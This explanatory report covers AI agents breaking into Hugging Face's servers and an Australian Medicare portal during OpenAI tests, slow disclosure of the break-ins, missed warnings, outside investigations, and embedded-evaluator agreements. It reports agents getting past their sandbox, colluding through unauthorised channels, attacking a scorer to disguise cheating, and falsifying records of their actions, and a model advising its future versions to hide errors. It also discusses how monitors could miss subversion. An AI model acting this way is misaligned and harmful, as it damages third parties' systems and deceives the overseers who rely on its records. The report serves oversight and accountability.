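At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked states to develop a common framework for AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). His request in effect sets a new deadline. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue those commitments.

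## Summer 2026: AI agents enter outside systems and employees respond

Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence worried that testing an AI model after it was finished might be too late. In June and July 2026, AI agents (models that can act on a computer, for example by running programs or using websites) broke into outside computer systems while OpenAI was training or testing the models behind them. The damage was limited, but the break-ins showed how promises about protocols, testing and openness worked in practice.

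The larger break-in was at Hugging Face, whose website developers use to share AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into software and bring back a hidden code as proof. The agents were meant to work alone, without internet access. They got online anyway, and between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An internal research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can now use, also took part. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

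Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved unpublished data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

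### How long it took to tell people

The table counts days from the start of each break-in and uses Australian dates for Medicare.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11 to 13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI knew | 20 July (9 days) | By 12 August (54 days at most) |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July (9 days) | 10 September (83 days) |
| The public heard of the break-in | 16 July (5 days) | 24 September (97 days) |
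| The public heard of OpenAI's part in it | 21 July (10 days) | 24 September (97 days) |
| First to disclose it | Hugging Face, without naming OpenAI | Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the Medicare break-in to 18 June because it was still 18 June in the United States. Counting from 18 June to the Australian date of OpenAI's notice gives 84 days, which is one day too many.

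Hugging Face found and stopped the intruders itself, then announced the attack in a post that did not identify OpenAI as the source, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI's staff discovered its connection to the attack on 20 July, when they followed up an alert in their own network and found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files.

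OpenAI then told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later. It had little to gain from waiting, since Hugging Face had already announced the attack and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence. The Medicare case is a better test of voluntary disclosure, because the Australian authorities did not know about the break-in until OpenAI told them.

OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in during a review of billions of agent runs, which it began after the attack on Hugging Face. Its security team had a record of the break-in by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI waited at least another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and then emailed an address for security tips from the public. The agency's staff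 first saw the email about 36 hours later. On 15 September they confirmed that the portal had a security hole, so other hackers could probably have used it for almost three months after the break-in.

The Australian government was also slow. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that the prime minister's office heard of the break-in nine days after OpenAI's email, and that Albanese told the public five days later. The documents show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

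OpenAI had written on 28 July that it would keep notifying the owners of affected services directly. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Although a developer may need a few days to confirm that its own agent was responsible, OpenAI had already documented this break-in by 12 August and still had not informed Australia when it published a 37-page report on the Hugging Face attack. Kwon said that OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately and is checking its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches.

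### Other developers and outside testers

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during testing before release. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The public therefore learned of the earliest case 91 to 120 days after it happened, a delay similar to the Medicare case's. Anthropic disclosed its cases nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. One company's disclosure may make it easier for others to come forward, or may prompt them to check their own records.

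METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, so the cause is unlikely to be carelessness specific to OpenAI. METR asked companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations.

Some incidents happened during tests by outside organisations. OpenAI disclosed one in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the agents internet access to make the conditions more realistic. Another happened at Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, because a setup mistake left its test environment connected to the internet. Independent evaluation carries a risk that the joint statements did not mention, because every outside organisation that tests a model's hacking skills needs containment as good as the developer's,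 and more testers mean more places where containment can fail. Scientists addressed containment in their own letter that autumn.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report published with it describe three of them.

In late May, more than six weeks before the attack, an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages with others through an unauthorised channel, and agents using the internet when they should have had no access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in an ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed one of OpenAI's internal systems. The security team found that someone or something had taken control of the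 system. The team made repairs and let the tests resume on 7 July. By 11 July the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

These decisions were harder to make at the time than they seem in hindsight. A test of hacking skills is likely to set off security alarms, so the alert in June was fairly weak evidence that anything had gone wrong. The observation in May was stronger evidence, because the agents had broken two specific limits. But the leaders who handled the July crash did not understand that the agents were communicating with each other, or why that mattered. OpenAI had most of the information it needed, but the information did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests.

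OpenAI now requires staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the alert on 27 June had counted as severe, this rule would probably have stopped the test. The rule shifts the burden of proof inside the company, as the Ditchley scientists wanted governments to do for developers. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Its existing response plan for AI safety incidents had not led anyone to stop the test in June.

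### Why testing before release did not help

Most of the joint statements treat testing as a way to find dangers before a model can do harm, but in this case the harm came from the test. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage, so a promise to test every model before release would not have covered it.

A related weakness of safety protocols is that the test that triggers stronger safeguards takes place before those safeguards apply. If Corvid's protocol tightens security only after Rook passes a hacking test, Rook takes that test under the looser security. The solution is to estimate a model's abilities before testing it and assume the worst. OpenAI now does something similar by requiring automated monitoring whenever it tests models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or trains them with tools.

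After the attack, OpenAI (2026) updated its first announcement to say that it would take the incident to its safety committees under its protocol, the Preparedness Framework, once it had completed its own review.

OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the filters it uses for customers, since refusals would have hidden what the models could do. It also ran the tests without its standard ChatGPT instructions or the software around the model. It later found that those instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during an ExploitGym test. OpenAI doesn't report how much they would have changed the models' scores.

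Monitoring does not involve the same trade-off, because a company can watch a model without making it less capable. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well the monitors would catch a different kind of incident. The monitors also depend on models reasoning in readable text, which the researchers Korbak and Balesni wanted companies to preserve.

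### What the outside investigators could see

METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI shows what outside investigators can add and how much they depend on the company. The three investigators had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to clear up questions about the data and fill gaps in it. They received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, along with the agents' messages to each other.

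The investigators corrected OpenAI's 21 July statement that the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test. METR found that the agents could already produce the hidden codes within hours of making contact with each other, but their reasoning showed that they expected the automatic scorer to reject any code obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The version of the scorer that OpenAI used did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

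This difference affects what a developer should fix. Hiding the answers better would not have helped here, because the agents already had them and were trying to make their cheating look legitimate. It may be enough when agents are still looking for answers.

It also makes the agents' attempts to falsify records of their own actions more worrying. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the records it evaluated. People who investigate such an incident, or have to report it, rely on these records.

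OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Some were probably impossible. OpenAI concluded that agents were more likely to take risks when they had a lot of time to work on a task they could not solve, and it is now training models to stop or ask for help. Some agents did stop, including one that reasoned that what the others were doing was "clearly unethical" and declined to take part.

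METR's staff acknowledge limits on their independence. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They write that this influenced some drafting and editing decisions but that they stand by their conclusions. Air crash investigators do not face this problem, because airlines can't refuse them access.

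METR's review was also narrow in scope. It did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI, which missed them, although it had little reason to invent such embarrassing details. METR also had far more material than three people could read, so it left much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

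Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given its agents. Those instructions would help outsiders judge how far the agents strayed from their task. Hugging Face's account of the attack was shorter than OpenAI's but more technical, and it included code and evidence from its own systems.

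### Whether OpenAI had to report the break-ins

California's law on frontier models was in force throughout, but it may not have required a report on either break-in. Neither is known to have killed or injured anyone or come close to the law's threshold for catastrophic harm. The agents in the Hugging Face case falsified records, so the law could still have required a report if OpenAI judged that this deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Such reports are confidential, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed one. OpenAI has signed the European code, but it could argue that the code does not apply to a research model it never put on the market.

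The Medicare case is harder to fit under the Californian definition because the known facts include no deception of OpenAI. An AI agent can apparently break into a foreign government's website without its developer having to report it to California. The state's law also does not require the developer to tell the victim. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

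American states were able to act without an incident report. In the week that OpenAI and METR published their findings, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. Attorneys general in other states had asked the company to preserve internal documents.

### What the employees asked for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,171 signatories by the next day. They argue that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then be too fast for people to understand or control the results. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time". Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for a coordinated slowdown do not yet exist.

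The statement's only request is for the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. It does not specify the tools, but one might let a country check how much computing power another country's developers are using for automated research.

The employees did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They also did not ask their employers to do anything, including testing, outside evaluation or incident reporting, and they did not mention the attack on Hugging Face. The statement must have taken time to draft and circulate, so the attack may have had little influence on its content, though some people may have signed because of the news.

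Journalists found no OpenAI employees among the signatories of the 2023 pause letter. This time, the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist; its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta AI's chief scientist; Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer; and several of Anthropic's co-founders. OpenAI and Anthropic also welcomed the statement as companies, which was easy for them to do because its request was addressed to the government.

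### What the signatories thought they were signing

Seventy-six signatories added personal comments, and they wanted quite different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race" and concluded that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", while the statement asks only for the means to bring about a slowdown. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, expects "unprecedented" risks but asks only for "responsibility and thoughtfulness", which a company could claim to show without slowing down.

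They also disagreed about who should act. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted AI companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who is not American, saw support from the United States as vital to the liberties of the free world.

These differences could matter in a negotiation. Suppose China offered to slow its AI research if the United States gave up part of its lead. Two people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in good faith could disagree about whether to accept. One who thinks the race itself is the main danger would have a strong reason to do so, while one who mainly wants democracies to stay ahead might refuse.

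They also worried about different dangers. Edward Hughes, chief scientist at Inherent, wanted time to understand how AI changes society. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, was worried about cyberattacks and cited ExploitGym as evidence that agents can now find and exploit weaknesses in real software. OpenAI's agents had been taking the ExploitGym test when they attacked Hugging Face.

Only about 6% of the signatories wrote comments, and people with strong views are probably more likely to do so. The rest may agree with each other more than the commenters do, or may simply have thought it sensible to prepare to slow down.

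### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI took nearly all of its steps to stop the work before the employees published their statement on 28 July, so the statement can't have prompted them. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym throughout the company. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with the research model's family, though it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. On 25 July, according to its technical report, it ended training and use of the research model and any models derived from it.

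OpenAI then began a broader pause. It suspended reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, according to its announcement of 18 August. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), while smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI also delayed the release of Astra, its next major model. The pause was shorter and narrower than the one requested in the pause letter, which had asked every developer to pause for six months.

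The attack is the best explanation for the August pause. OpenAI used the time to secure its research systems and moved staff to security and alignment work, which fits the problems the attack had exposed. The company gives Astra's capabilities as a second reason for its stricter safeguards. A more capable model in the same poorly monitored tests could have done more damage.

The employees' statement may have influenced how OpenAI presented the decision. The company called its announcement an update on "pacing model development" and later wrote of "pacing capabilities when needed", which resembles the statement's language. But the employees had asked a government to develop tools for many countries, and a two-week pause at one company did little to provide those tools. The employees' support may have made it easier for managers to accept the delay, although there is no direct evidence of this.

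OpenAI also had commercial reasons to pause. It reported "significant cost and delays" to its research, but a second attack could have cost it more in lawsuits and lost customers, especially with state attorneys general already asking questions. The timing of the pause doesn't show whether OpenAI was motivated by these commercial concerns or by safety, because both were reasons to stop until it had repaired its systems. The two motives would call for different decisions only if a longer pause made the public safer but let a rival overtake the company.

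OpenAI slowed down without waiting for its rivals to agree. The attack had probably changed the incentives in the race between developers, because continuing as before now risked another break-in with the whole industry watching.

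## Autumn 2026: independent evaluators inside the companies

When OpenAI paused part of its training in August 2026, outsiders had to rely on the company's account of what it had stopped and for how long. In an essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so they could check such claims. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei considers this access the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. He committed Anthropic to it immediately and called on governments to require the same of its rivals.

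OpenAI had supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of deception, hacking and the planning of laboratory work. Unlike those testers, an embedded evaluator studies the company as well as the model. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's claim that such evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it describes. In an example that TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* attributes to John Steidley of Palisade Research, a model always shuts down when testers tell it to, and an evaluator who can read the training records can find out whether the company trained it to pass that particular test.

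Sam Altman replied the same day. He wrote that evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and that OpenAI would adopt them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. His brief reply did not specify how many evaluators would come, how long they would stay or what they could publish. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but did not outline a policy for xAI, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

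### The evaluators' five conditions

Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations proposed terms in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They welcomed the companies' interest, citing posts by Amodei, Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. They then asked all frontier companies to embed evaluators on at least five conditions:

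1. **Independence.** AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any reward depend on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control and discloses its conflicts of interest.
2. **Several evaluators.** Each company should embed several organisations with expertise in different risks, and encourage them to explain where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
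3. **Transparency.** Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. The company may seek redactions only within a time limit and to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators need reasonable protection from lawsuits over unflattering conclusions, and funding that they would keep after reaching them.
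5. **Access.** Evaluators should get the same relevant systems, data, tools and offices as senior employees who do comparable work, and talk to staff one-on-one. The exceptions protect sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

The third and fifth conditions treat trade secrets differently. A company could keep a secret training method out of the published report but could not hide it from the evaluators. Companies have some reason to resist sharing it, because an evaluator who has seen one developer's method may work at a rival's office next. METR, for example, now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

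Funding is another difficulty. A fixed fee would satisfy the first condition, since it does not depend on the findings, but an evaluator who hopes for another contract next year still has a reason to go easy on the company. A fund that all developers pay into could solve this if the companies did not control who receives the money. The signatories asked for secure funding but did not choose a mechanism.

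The signatories were an unusually mixed group. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as Arvind Narayanan, who had criticised the pause letter for exaggerating AI's dangers, and Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League. People who disagree about extinction can still agree that a company should not be the only judge of its own product. Other signatories work for organisations that carry out evaluations, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio. Their experience makes the conditions more credible, but their organisations would also benefit if every company had to embed several evaluators.

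### What a standard would add

The signatories wanted such conditions to become standardised and enforced. They cited AEF-1, a standard that defines terms for evaluations, as an example. If evaluators commonly use the same terms, they don't have to negotiate every right from scratch, and a company can't as easily choose whichever evaluator asks for the least. Readers can also see more quickly which of the usual rights are missing.

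The letter lists three early adopters of AEF-1: a mental-health evaluation by Transluce, principles published by SecureBio, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR states in its report that, except where noted, the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions, which helps readers judge how far to trust the redacted report.

But a voluntary standard helps only in projects where the company accepts it, and METR got worse terms for its next major assignment. In June it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its published post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. Readers could not tell whether METR would have written something different without that review.

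### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

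Each company promised four layers of control. The text is in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, including for unintended hacking
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that makes its own assessment of the same question
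- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes problems

The third layer is much weaker than what Amodei had proposed. It requires only one outside firm, which doesn't have to work inside the company, see what employees see or publish anything. The firm assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If Corvid intends its monitor to read 1% of Rook's activity, an auditor can confirm that it reads 1% and find nothing wrong. The fourth layer is more useful to evaluators because it gives them a way to reach the board, as requested in the letter.

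Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. It also does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and wrote that it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Juan Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the Accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but thought it left questions unanswered. Basu (2026) summarised the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

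### Anthropic gives METR the access of an employee

In mid-October Reuters reported that during negotiations Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. On 14 October METR published its own proposal, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

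Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Staff may share information with them, but customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture are off limits.

METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company's statement that it "cannot veto publication" (translated from the Spanish). Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined beforehand. METR may publicly describe these redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. This right to comment discourages excessive redaction, because the company would have to explain why its own evaluator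 objected.

METR is the only organisation on the highest of three levels. Evaluators on the middle level see less but have similar publication rights. Those on the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is on the lowest level, and Anthropic says it will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish after its current review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

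Anthropic set four requirements for evaluators of its most advanced models: expertise, independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. Expertise includes the ability to recognise when a test has failed, for example because the model is only pretending to share its developer's aims. To be independent, evaluators cannot hold shares in the company or receive funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. The lowest level does not meet the requirement of freedom to publish, so SecureBio's work there is closer to a commissioned review.

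### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. It promised them access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a different task for each organisation.

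Apollo's task is the best documented. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, though Apollo did not say when they would start. They will assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model's covert efforts to work against its developers' intentions:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

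Checking the first claim requires access to training. OpenAI has reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions advising its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo's staff can look at the rewards to see whether hiding errors earned the model a higher score.

The fourth claim determines how much weight the second and third deserve. Suppose a model attempts subversion ten times, and monitors have the same independent chance of catching each attempt. If that chance is 90%, they will almost certainly catch at least one, but if it is 10%, they will miss all ten about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). In the second case, finding no attempts is poor evidence that none occurred.

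METR's main task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR would set its own priorities within that run. It has also provisionally agreed to assess OpenAI's monitors. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish some of what it learns.

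### What an evaluator may do with a warning

OpenAI and Apollo agreed on detailed rules about evidence. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by the newsletter writer known as thezvi, reproduces Apollo's summary of them. Suppose Corvid accepts the same rules, and one of its engineers tells an evaluator that Rook's monitor was switched off for three weeks.

- The conversation can take place freely only if Corvid has authorised the engineer to speak with evaluators. They can suggest people to add, but Corvid decides.
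- The evaluators cannot publish what the engineer told them unless Corvid formally attests to it or they can establish it independently.
- They might find the gap in the monitoring logs, but Corvid may withhold data for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It may not withhold data merely because they are unfavourable.
- If Corvid refuses to attest and the logs are unavailable, the evaluators can publish only that it refused and how this limits their conclusions.

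One reason to require confirmation is that the engineer might be mistaken, and a false report could do serious damage. But the evaluators can't tell the public about the three weeks, and readers may not guess that a refused attestation concerned something so important. Under the terms Anthropic has described, METR could publish the fact unless it fell into a redaction category.

### How the agreements compare with the letter

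The comparison uses the terms that the companies and evaluators had made public by the end of November 2026.

| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Met for METR, which takes no payment and can publish without approval | Partly met: Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and payment terms for three of the four are not known |
| Several evaluators | Partly met: only METR has employee-level access | Partly met: four organisations, but all focus on alignment and safeguards |
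| Transparency | Partly met: METR can publish and dispute redactions; direct access to the board is not known | Partly met: Apollo can publish and explain redactions, but needs attestation or independent proof for what staff say |
| Protection from retaliation | Not known | Not known |
| Access equal to that of privileged staff | Partly met: close to that of risk staff, but model architecture is excluded | Not met: access covers agreed questions, models and employees |

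Anthropic comes closer to the letter on access and publication, while OpenAI has brought in more organisations. But Anthropic's exclusion of model architecture departs from the letter, under which trade secrets are a reason to redact a report but not to withhold information from evaluators. The unknowns in the fourth row matter because a company could retaliate without suing, by declining to renew an agreement and so ending the access an evaluator's work depends on.

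### How much the letter changed

These efforts began before the letter. Amodei and Altman had made their pledges six days earlier, and Infobae reports that Anthropic had been building its three levels since the previous year. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. METR (2026) published a second version of its review of the February report's section on automated AI research, and expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly.

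The Accord probably influenced OpenAI more. The company wrote that its agreements support its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge, and worries that the company is retreating to the easier promise. But a single auditor would have satisfied the Accord and OpenAI chose four organisations, so the Accord can't fully explain its decision.

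If the letter had an effect, it was most likely on the terms. In June OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's post, and by October Anthropic had given up any veto over METR's reports. The right to dispute redactions also fits the letter's condition on transparency. But METR had been publishing statements about redactions since at least May, and it negotiated directly with Anthropic. Amodei had named METR in his essay as an example of a suitable evaluator, so a public refusal by METR would have embarrassed him. This gave METR bargaining power independent of the letter, though the letter could have added to it.

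### Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia

The other four companies that signed the Accord are not known to have made a comparable agreement. Google and Meta had, however, taken part in METR's pilot study in February and March, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, and let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. Hassabis's post suggests that Google DeepMind is open to going further.

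xAI has provided METR with access and free use of its models in the past, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Musk has endorsed Amodei's argument and signed the Accord, but also said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. Embedded evaluators would be especially useful under that approach, since the most capable models would exist only inside the companies. Nvidia's signature is harder to interpret. It is best known for selling chips to the other signatories, and the Accord doesn't specify how its duties apply to a supplier.

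### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Most of the criticism has concerned OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases the company approves each member of the evaluation teams and chooses which employees they may speak to. OpenAI also admitted in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the restrictions it describes come from the companies' and evaluators' own announcements.

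NPR reported further limits, according to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which is a weak source for the details. Evaluators reportedly have no access to OpenAI's internal messaging and must involve its managers before speaking substantively with employees not on the approved list. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had dismissed that autumn, complained that the company treated auditors like contractors hired for specific tasks. He has a grievance, but he had worked with METR's investigators and knows what such work needs.

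An OpenAI spokesperson replied that there are no established industry standards for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and OpenAI has a process for confirming what they learn informally. The reply about standards is only partly convincing, because although the industry had not settled on one, OpenAI could have started from the letter's conditions, AEF-1 or METR's October proposal.

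Apollo considers employee-level access necessary for a truly independent evaluation, but calls the pilot an ambitious first step. It also values OpenAI's permission to describe the limits of the work publicly. Mowshowitz agrees that the four organisations are credible and their investigations worth having, but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. On the announced terms he is right, because Altman promised employee-like access and OpenAI has provided access only to selected material. The pilot may lead to more access, but OpenAI has not committed to a date.

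### Too few people, and the question of who pays

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs raised a problem that also applies to Anthropic: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks, which Anthropic used as its comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of experience with them. Evaluators with an employee's access also get an employee's volume of documents, and six people may spend most of their time keeping up with it.

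How serious this is depends on how many runs were involved in the incident evaluators are looking for. Suppose they can check a random 2% of a company's agent runs. If 700 runs took part in an attack, as at Hugging Face, the chance of missing all of them is less than one in a million (0.98⁷⁰⁰). Evaluators would have a 98% chance of missing a single run that broke into a government website, as in the Medicare case. Searching with AI tools can improve on random checks, though METR's investigators found such tools unreliable.

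Apollo's six people can still do far more than earlier investigators could. If they work full time for four months, they will put in about 500 working days in total, compared with 18 for the three people who spent six days at OpenAI.

The companies also choose their evaluators, which experts told Reuters could compromise independence. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it relies on free access to models. Goodfire has a closer commercial relationship with OpenAI. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's task looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which suggests that it values its independence, but an evaluator that OpenAI might one day buy doesn't fit the letter's first condition well.

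According to TecnoAndroid, many safety researchers, including some at Apollo, believe that permanent outside observers could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. An outsider with no stake in finishing the tests might have taken the early warnings more seriously than OpenAI's staff did. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced that its evaluators can stop a run. An observer would have had to persuade the same staff or publish a warning in time to prevent the attack.

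All of these arrangements depend on the companies' goodwill, because no law requires them and the Accord is unenforceable. In September, Karpf had asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Amodei answers that voluntary steps can begin sooner than legislation, and in his November essay he included embedded evaluators among five elements he wants in a law.

### Findings so far

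As of early December 2026, none of the new embedded teams is known to have published a report. METR has promised that its report on Anthropic will describe the scope, access and limitations of its work. Apollo plans two reports on OpenAI, one on whether training rewarded subversion and one on the other three claims, and each will list the questions Apollo could not assess.

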